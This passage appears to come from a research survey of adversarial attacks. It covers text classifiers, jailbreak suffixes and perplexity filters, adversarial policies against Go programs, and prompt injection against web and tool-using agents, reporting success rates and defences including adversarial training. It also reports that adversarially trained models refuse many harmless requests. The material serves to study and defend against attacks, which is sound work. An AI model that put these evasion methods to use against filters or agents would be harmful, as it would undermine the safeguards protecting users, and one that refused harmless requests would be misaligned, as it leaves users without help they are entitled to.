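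Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It rejects any swap that adds a grammatical error, and it requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They chose these thresholds so that judges would on average agree that the meaning survived. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against BERT classifiers, and how much of the drop in success rate disappears when one of the new rules is removed.

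| Dataset | Original attack | All stricter rules | Without the word-similarity rule | Without the grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

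Once the other rules are in place, requiring correct grammar barely lowers the attack's success rate. Most of the drop in success comes from the word-similarity rule, which leaves few synonyms to try. On the film-review sentences, GeneticAttack's search made over 160 times as many queries under the same rules, but success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. These results cover only one-for-one word swaps, and a sentence can also be rewritten to keep its meaning while sharing few words with the original.

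### Meaning and label

In the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 adults reviews of up to 50 words, some unaltered and some changed by one of nine word-level attacks. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative, whether its grammar was correct, how clear it was, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.

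Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered reviews. They suspected that 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals had been altered. On a four-point scale, clarity fell from 3.44 for the originals to 2.60 for the altered reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class, but this figure includes mistakes that readers also make on ordinary reviews. If people misread altered reviews as often as originals, the attacks may have reversed the true sentiment of about 22% of them, or made about 44% so ambiguous that readers had to guess. Accuracy also varied widely between attacks. Participants were right only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing, but 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, which is not significantly worse than for the originals.

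TextFooler can do well here and badly in the earlier study because a review can lose its meaning but keep its sentiment. "The conspiracy is never dull" no longer refers to the plot of a story, but it is still praise. A sentiment classifier that labels it negative is wrong, but a rule that requires the full meaning to be preserved would discard the example. The fall from around 90% to around 10% therefore makes these classifiers look more robust than they are.

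In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran TextFooler on 170 film reviews and had people rate the results. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 99.4% of the reviews, and in 93% of those cases the raters still saw the original sentiment, so the classifier was wrong on about 92% of all the reviews.

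They also had 43 crowdworkers attack the same classifier by swapping single words and seeing the model's answer after each change. The workers succeeded 86% of the time when any swap was allowed and 49% of the time when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Raters found that only 58% of the successes under that restriction had kept their sentiment, so the workers produced valid attacks on about 28% of the reviews. They needed 10.9 queries on average, while some of the search algorithms needed thousands. People do better than search algorithms against chatbots, but there they can rewrite whole passages instead of single words.

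Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, report that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks are invalid or ambiguous, but people never saw most of those examples. Automatic filters first removed the 60% to 80% of examples that failed to fool two other models or changed too much of the text. An example that fools only one model can still expose a genuine error, so failing to fool the others doesn't show that its meaning changed. Five annotators then judged each remaining example, and roughly 50% to 70% of these were rejected because the annotators disagreed or the label had changed.

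Newer attacks have not clearly improved on this. *LBA* (2026) compares five attacks that use only the classifier's final label and are limited to very few queries. GPT-4o judged that 61% to 66% of their altered film reviews kept the original label and 28% to 38% were fluent. A language model is a questionable judge of text designed to fool language models, but these figures are close to people's judgments of the worse attacks in 2023.

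### Typos and look-alike letters

Misspellings preserve meaning more easily, because readers correct them without effort. Wang and colleagues rate a typo-based attack as the most valid of the automated attacks they tested. On sentiment sentences, annotators' agreement about its examples scored 0.50, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the other word-level attacks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

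Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, limit the attacker by edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Their attack, Charmer, first puts a test character at every position to find the 20 where a change affects the loss most. It then tries each character of the alphabet at those positions, keeps the most damaging edit and repeats. Against a BERT sentiment classifier, Charmer succeeded every time and averaged 1.47 edits, while TextFooler succeeded 95.16% of the time and averaged 17.17. Against a Llama 2 classifier, a faster version of Charmer succeeded 95.47% of the time and averaged 2.55 edits.

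Edit distance tracks changes in meaning better than the number of changed words does, but neither guarantees that the meaning is preserved. Deleting the "n" from "never" turns the example review into "The plot is ever dull". Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence encoder, which may miss such changes.

One spelling-correction defence held the Charmer attack to a success rate of 0.96%, but only when the attacker followed five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged. The rules keep every word recognizable, but an attacker needs only the sentence as a whole to make sense. Allowing characters other than lowercase English letters raised the success rate to 98.09%, and removing all the rules raised it to 100%.

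Some changes to text are invisible. Computers store letters as numeric codes, and different codes can produce the same shape on a screen or no shape. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that a model may treat a word with such a substitution as unknown or split it into the wrong tokens. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that characters that only look similar sharply reduced the performance of language systems but had little or no effect on people. These attacks also work outside the laboratory. In tests for *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), messages with invisible or look-alike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

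Replacing letters with look-alikes is the closest text equivalent of an imperceptible change to an image, but it is easier to undo. Software can recover the exact original by restoring the ordinary letters, while subtracting adversarial noise from a photograph requires knowing what the noise was.

### Who needs the text to make sense

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that constraints on an attacker should come from a realistic situation. In one example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. The viewers want to watch the fight and don't mind obvious cropping, so the attacker has to preserve the content but can visibly alter the picture. A spammer also has to get an offer across to recipients, who have no original message to compare it with.

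A user attacking a chatbot has even more freedom. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people don't check what users type, so making an attack invisible has little value.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email to an agent's owner may need the instruction to look ordinary if the owner also reads the email. If only the agent reads it, the text has to make sense to a person only as much as is needed to pass a filter.

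### Fluency as a measurable limit

Such a filter can use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4} \approx 3.2$. Replacing the last token with one of probability 0.00004 raises the perplexity tenfold, to about 32. In a text of 40 tokens, the same replacement would raise it by only 26%, so a filter that averages over a long text can miss a short stretch of nonsense. A windowed filter avoids this by checking a few tokens at a time.

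In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on 20-token GCG suffixes. They set the threshold just high enough to pass every request in a benchmark of harmful requests without suffixes. The filters caught practically all of the attacks. The researchers then changed GCG's loss to

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ppl}},$$

where the second term penalizes high perplexity. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes nearly always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and they had lost most of their effect on the model. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens helped, with 52% of attacks succeeding and 32% passing the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues contrast this with vision, where they would expect an optimizer to satisfy both terms quickly.

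The windowed filter's main drawback was that it flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the filter would raise about 89 false alarms for every attack it caught. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. An agent that handles such material would therefore probably trigger more false alarms.

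Later searches got past the filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a random search that discards every candidate the filter would catch. The search still broke a version of Llama 2 with strong safety training. The test used a windowed perplexity threshold of 5,000, which was loose enough to avoid nearly all false alarms. Text can stay below that threshold even if its tokens have a typical probability of one in 4,000, so the attacker didn't need fluent prose.

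Other attacks hardly stand out. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), the BEAST attack raised a text's highest perplexity in only two of 21 cases. *LinkPrompt* (2024) reports that more natural trigger phrases usually lost less of their effect when a filter removed suspicious words, although it targeted classifiers, not chatbots. In the Gemini tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable injections and poorly on readable ones. GCG's modified loss therefore failed in 2023 partly because the search was weak, as did earlier attempts to break Vicuna.

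### Whether the constraints protect anything

A classifier that mislabels an ungrammatical review does so whether or not researchers count the review as a valid attack. Tests of how accurately a classifier labels text must exclude changes that alter the true label, because otherwise correct answers would count as errors. Also requiring attacks to preserve the full meaning and stay grammatical excludes some real errors.

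The constraints protect a system only if something such as a reader or filter enforces them, and readers do this unreliably. If 1% of reviews were altered and a moderator was as suspicious as the participants in the 2023 study, only about 3% of the reviews the moderator removed would be altered. Even perfect enforcement would not stop attacks that preserve the text's meaning, including one or two well-placed typos.

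Filters leave an attacker fewer strings to search, which can make an attack harder or defeat a weak algorithm. But when an agent reads email unattended, no human is there to notice gibberish, so a security test that leaves out gibberish will underestimate the agent's risk.

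## Games and software agents, where actions are discrete

A Go program places a stone on one of 361 points, and a software agent clicks a button or runs a command. Neither can blend two actions. The system still chooses using continuous scores that a neural network computes for the options, and each action changes the system's next input.

### From scores to actions

Suppose an email agent scores "archive" at 2.00 and "delete" at 1.95, and always takes the higher-scoring option. An attacker who raises the score for "delete" by 0.10 makes the agent delete the message. If the agent instead chose at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, the same shift would raise the chance of deletion only from 48.8% to 51.2%. With scores of 5 and 1, the shift would hardly matter under either rule. Most small disturbances therefore don't affect an agent that takes the top option, but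 one that changes which option scores highest can change the agent's behaviour completely.

An image classifier's mistake ends with the wrong label, while an agent's mistake becomes part of the situation in which it takes its next step. If an agent has a 1% chance of being diverted at each step, the chance of at least one diversion in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

This assumes that each step has a 1% chance of diversion if nothing has gone wrong before it. But diversions at different steps often share a cause. If one run in a hundred begins on a page that fools the agent at every step, and no other run is diverted, the chance of diversion is 1% for each step and also 1% for the whole run. If a run can contain at most one diversion, the chances at its 50 steps add up to 50%. A 1% chance per step can therefore mean anything from a 1% to a 50% chance over the run.

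### Opponents that win by how they behave

Early attacks on game-playing systems altered the images the systems took as input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) made small pixel changes to the images seen by systems playing four Atari games. The systems played worse, and the changes often also worked on other policies (the rules by which systems pick their actions) trained for the same game. But a rival driver or player usually can't edit another system's camera image, and can influence it only by acting.

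Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, therefore trained opponents to win through behaviour alone. They kept the victim's policy $\pi_v$ fixed, which turns a two-player game into a one-player problem:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the next state of the game after both players act in state $s$, and $a_\alpha$ and $a_v$ are the attacker's and the victim's actions. The attacker treats the victim as part of the environment. It has no gradient through the victim or the simulator, so it uses reinforcement learning, playing many games and becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to wins.

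Gleave and colleagues tested a game in which one simulated humanoid robot has to run past another to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time by lying on the ground in a contorted position, which made the runner fall over without being touched. When they hid the blocker's real position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it lost more often to the ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games.

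Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it.

Gleave and colleagues also found the attack less effective in sumo matches between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, than between humanoids, whose positions take 24. They interpret this as evidence that larger inputs make a victim more vulnerable. However, the robots differ in other ways, and the four-legged ones are presumably harder to topple.

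### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

The robots' movements are continuous, so a small change in a victim's actions can make it fall. Go has discrete positions and moves. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

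Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker with much the same method that produced KataGo, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the move. The researchers had to be able to run the network on arbitrary positions, but they didn't need access to its weights or gradients. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so they trained it against early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved.

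The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under a scoring rule for computer Go. Other researchers objected that players normally remove dead stones before scoring, and that the attacker would then lose. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the outcome could still change, and trained a second attacker.

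The second attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack doesn't depend on the scoring rule. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each. Still, increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, reduced the attacker's win rate by only about 25 points. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

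The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. It wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing stronger Go.

People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several leading Go programs.

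The trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But the human expert, using the same idea, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The attacker's search predicted every opponent's moves as if the opponent were KataGo, while a person could adapt the idea to the opponent. An optimized attack can therefore transfer poorly even when several systems share the weakness it exploits.

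### Stones that should change nothing

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the Go equivalent of a small pixel change. They added one or two stones that leave the right move unchanged. The added stones may change the current player's chance of winning by at most 0.1, as estimated by KataGo, a strong Go program, using 800 simulations per move. Each added stone must also be worth no more than a pass and lie in territory that already belongs to one of the players. An attack on the choice of move succeeds if the program plays well on the original board but, on the altered one, plays a move that lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.5, even though its original move would still be good there.

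An average game offers about 600,000 altered boards, too many for the judge to check. Lan and colleagues avoided most of this work without using gradients. To mislead the program's own estimate $v$ by at least 0.5, an altered board must satisfy

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge |v(s') - V(s')| - |V(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

Computing the left-hand side takes just one quick evaluation of each altered board, because $V(s)$ is already known. This test eliminated over 99% of the candidates, and the judge examined the rest. GCG uses the gradient for this kind of screening.

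The attack found a blunder by KataGo's network alone in 92% of games when it could add up to two stones. It also found blunders in all 19 games tested from AlphaGo Zero's play against itself when the agent used no tree search, and in 13 of them when the agent ran 50 simulations. A game counts if the attack works at any point in it, so these rates don't measure how common such positions are.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognized every blunder the networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because search tends to avoid the most obvious mistakes.

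Wang and colleagues object that the attack is unrealistic because KataGo also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered history implies that it has just chosen a strange move itself. They add that an attacker who can place an opponent's stones has easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues did find that the programs rely heavily on the latest move. Averaging KataGo's output over two orderings of the moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%, so the move history explains only part of the weakness.

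### Three defences for Go programs

From mid-December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published an early version of their results, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also stop new attackers.

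Their second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. Their third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that local processing might explain why it misjudges large rings.

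| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
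| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking one back. The other attacks are new versions of the ring that differ in size, shape or the stones inside. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one didn't reliably protect it against the next.

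In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, KataGo's developer said that there are combinatorially many kinds of cyclic fight. Once an attacker has found one that works, it gains little by finding others, so which version it finds is somewhat arbitrary. A defence based on examples would then have to cover far more versions than a few attackers produce. In the nine-round training, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

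The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against a victim using shallow search, with under 5% of the victim's training computation, but further training hardly helped it when the victim used 4,096 visits. The ninth attacker did much better against deep search, but it had trained against every earlier version of the defended program, which an outside attacker might not be able to do.

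The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only against an opponent with the same weakness never learns to exploit it. They didn't test this, and language models mostly learn in other ways, so self-play may not explain the weaknesses of language models, even if those are also hard to patch.

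### A misjudgment without a change of aim

Go is a favourable setting for robustness because the rules are exact, KataGo is far better than any person, and each player expects the other to try to win. An attacker can't make imperceptible changes and has only a few hundred legal moves per turn. KataGo was still exploitable, so neither discrete inputs and actions nor superhuman skill is enough to make a system robust.

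The experiments don't show that KataGo had another aim. For most of a losing game against the cyclic attack, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. Comparing positions that differed by a single stone, Wang and colleagues found that completing the ring strongly changed a few channels in one layer of the network, and that adversarial training changed the same channels. All of this fits a program that tries to win and misreads the board. If KataGo had been trying to lose, one might expect its estimate to fall when it made the losing move. (Experiments with planted misbehaviour can test for hidden aims more directly, because the researchers know what they planted.)

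The Go case does show, though, that ordinary use can fail to reveal a weakness that a person could learn to exploit from game records. KataGo had been public since 2019 and had performed well for years. Professionals used it for practice and analysis, yet apparently nobody exploited the ring before an automated search found it.

### False descriptions and new goals

An opponent can mislead a Go program about the position but can't give it a new objective. A software agent takes its objective from text, so an attacker can try to replace that objective. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds of attack on shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. In some of its 200 tasks, the attacker tries to make an agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tries to make the agent do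 something the user hasn't asked for, such as adding the attacker's product to a cart.

The attacker controlled either a piece of text in one listing or one product image, and could change each of the image's pixels by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The text attack succeeded 40% of the time on an agent built on GPT-4o. The image attack succeeded 31% of the time when the agent used captions from an open model whose gradients the attacker could use, 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions, and 10% when there were no captions.

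The text attacks did better than the image attacks, but they were also less constrained. The text could contain anything and had been chosen to work on a related model, GPT-4V. The image had to look unchanged and took up less than 5% of the page, and in the two weaker attacks it also had to transfer from other models.

With the open captioning model, 92% of captions carried the attacker's message, but only 31% of attempts reached the attacker's goal. When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, some attempts fail at each one. Adding steps therefore makes such an attack less likely to work, whereas it gives an attacker who needs only one success in a long run more chances.

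Adding a second model to check the agent's work cut the attack's success rate from 31% to 25% if the attacker couldn't influence the checker, but raised it to 36% if the attacker could. A tree search over possible actions had similar effects, with rates of 26% and 38%. With 200 tasks, differences of five to seven points are only suggestive. A plausible explanation for the increases is that a compromised checker can reject correct actions and recommend the attacker's, and that an agent that considers more options is more likely to come across a bad one.

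### Hitting the right button

A web agent's model acts on a page through software, which typically labels the buttons, links and images and gives the model the list with a screenshot. The model's output is in ordinary language, and the software extracts a command such as "click element 21" and runs it. If the page loads differently, the same button may be element 14, and an attack that always produces "21" would make the agent click on something else.

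Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. By that standard, earlier image attacks averaged success rates of at most 17.4%. Their own attack, which accounted for the whole path from page to action, succeeded 91.9% of the time across 2,250 tasks and six models. It needed the agent's code and the model's weights in advance, but at test time it changed only one image on the page.

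The discrete labels and the extraction step had stopped attacks that ignored them, but offered little protection against an attack designed to account for them. The earlier low success rates were therefore due more to weak attacks than to robust agents, much as weak text searches had once made Vicuna look robust. *WebInject* (2025) reports a similar rate of 97.2% for optimized pixel changes, but its attacker controls the whole page.

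### The same instruction as text and as a picture

Wu and colleagues compared a written message with an almost invisible change to a photograph. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the form of the input. It gave agents documents and tool outputs containing injected instructions, either as text or as a picture of the same text, and models could read both.

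The table shows how often agents carried out the injected instruction in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and banking. The fixed injections are seven templates. The adaptive injections come from automated searches and 144 hours of work by paid experts. They were tested on banking tasks, where a case counts as a success if any of the collected injections works.

| Model | Fixed, as text | Fixed, as picture | Adaptive, as text | Adaptive, as picture |
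|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100% | 97.8% |

Text attacks succeeded against the agents more often than image attacks, in some cases by a wide margin. For the two most robust models, the difference under adaptive attack is too small to mean much. The percentages are consistent with a test of 42 cases, in which the difference would be one case for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the fixed templates but almost none of the adaptive text attacks, which shows how misleading fixed tests can be. Nasr and colleagues had found the same problem in published defences.

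Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction training that uses mostly text. In the open model Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the success rate of text injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of picture injections only from 0% to 4.8%. Fine-tuning three models on harmless instructions shown as pictures raised the success rate of picture injections by 13 to 19 percentage points. But the untuned version of InternVL3.5-38B already followed 50.0% of text injections and 2.4% of picture injections, so instruction training can't be the whole explanation.

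The researchers propose converting all untrusted text into images as a defence. On software tasks, where one misread character can ruin an edit, this lowered the accuracy of two of three models by 9 to 10 points. It doesn't help agents that already work from screenshots, and the researchers didn't test it against optimized pixel changes. The results by Han and colleagues therefore don't conflict with evidence that such changes work. Readable instructions in an image are a weak attack, but someone who has the agent's gradients can use an image to attack it effectively.

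### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

Anthropic explains that browser agents are especially exposed because any page, document or advertisement can carry an injection, and the agent can take many different actions in response. Vulnerability also depends heavily on the type of task. In February 2026 tests that VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by that point.

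These attempts were clearly not independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and hardly ever in others. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore have overstated the risk in the resistant scenarios and understated it in the vulnerable ones.

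Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that encountered 50 independent attacks would have a 69% chance of following at least one. Most pages contain no injection, so an ordinary user's risk is far lower. But attackers can write new injections after seeing which ones fail, and these may not resemble the 129 in the test.

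## Adversarial search used to train and audit models

Developers run the same kinds of search as attackers, either to train a model on the failures they find or to check it before release. They want to know that no failures are left, whereas an attacker needs to find only one. Anything that makes the search harder protects the model from weak attackers, but it also leaves failures that the developers haven't found.

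### The cost of the inner search

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training example, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model does better on the changed examples. Each adjustment can alter which changes are most damaging, so the search has to continue throughout training.

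About ten PGD steps usually produce an attack strong enough for training an image classifier. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. A full GCG search takes 256,000 model evaluations, far too many to repeat throughout training. R2D2, an early method for training language models on GCG suffixes, runs a much shorter search, which takes 2,565 forward and five backward passes per attack according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*.

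### Embeddings as a substitute for tokens

The same paper replaces the token search with gradient steps on embeddings, in a method called CAT. The attack adds a small vector to every token embedding in a harmful request and takes ten steps towards making a harmful answer $\hat y$ more likely. Training then lowers

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u),$$

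where $y$ is a refusal and $(x_u, y_u)$ an ordinary request with its answer. The first two terms make the model refuse under attack. The third discourages it from refusing everything.

One such attack takes 20 passes, about 1/128 as many as R2D2's. The paper reports that a whole training run of CAPO, a variant of CAT, used 299 times less computation than R2D2's. Most of that difference arises because CAPO trained on about 22 times fewer examples, which is unrelated to whether the attack searches over tokens. R2D2 averaged only about 13 times as many passes per example as CAPO, because it reuses its suffixes for several training steps.

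The embedding perturbations are far too small to turn one token into another. Their length was at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, while two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart. Training on them still made five models with two to seven billion parameters more robust to token attacks. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not make Gemma, one of the five, more robust. Across versions of Gemma, the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only four versions were compared.

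*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps explain why embedding perturbations protect against attacks on the original input. In the simplified model, however, the original inputs are also continuous vectors, which a linear map turns into embeddings. Like the earlier analysis by Fu and colleagues, the theory leaves out the gaps between tokens.

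### Rewordings, suffixes and refusals

*MixAT* (2025) compares several kinds of adversarial training on the same models. Its own method rewords a harmful request persuasively and then adds an embedding perturbation to the result. Half of the training attacks use both steps, and the other half skip the rewording.

The table shows results for the model Zephyr-7B. The "any attack" column counts a request as successfully attacked if at least one of seven methods worked, including asking directly. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests come from the XSTest benchmark and superficially resemble harmful ones.

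| Trained on | GCG | Persuasive rewording | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and perturbations (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

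CAT blocked GCG almost as well as R2D2 did, although it never trained on a token attack. Both did much worse against rewordings, and neither had trained on requests that a persuasive person might write. R2D2 had a similar gap even though it trained on real tokens, so the main weakness of embedding training wasn't that its perturbations matched no text.

The attack success rates come from only 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The rates also seem to depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, succeeded 40% of the time against the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the one trained with CAT. *MixAT* tested the released versions of both models and found the opposite ranking, with 7.5% for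 R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT.

Adding GCG suffixes to only a tenth of MixAT's training attacks increased the training time for Zephyr from about two hours to 16, even though each search ran for just 100 steps. Reusing old attacks is cheaper but gives less protection. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests that some attack could break doubled on Zephyr, from 12.5% to 25%. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for the normal method where its table has 15.0%, a difference of one request.)

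Tests of knowledge hardly show the loss of usefulness. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 77.7% to 75.6%. But the model's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 85.3 to 62.3, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 40.4%. The model trained with R2D2 refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me" but agreed when asked politely, and it treated harmful requests the same way. It had apparently learned to refuse a grammatical form common in the training data.

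### Attackers that learn

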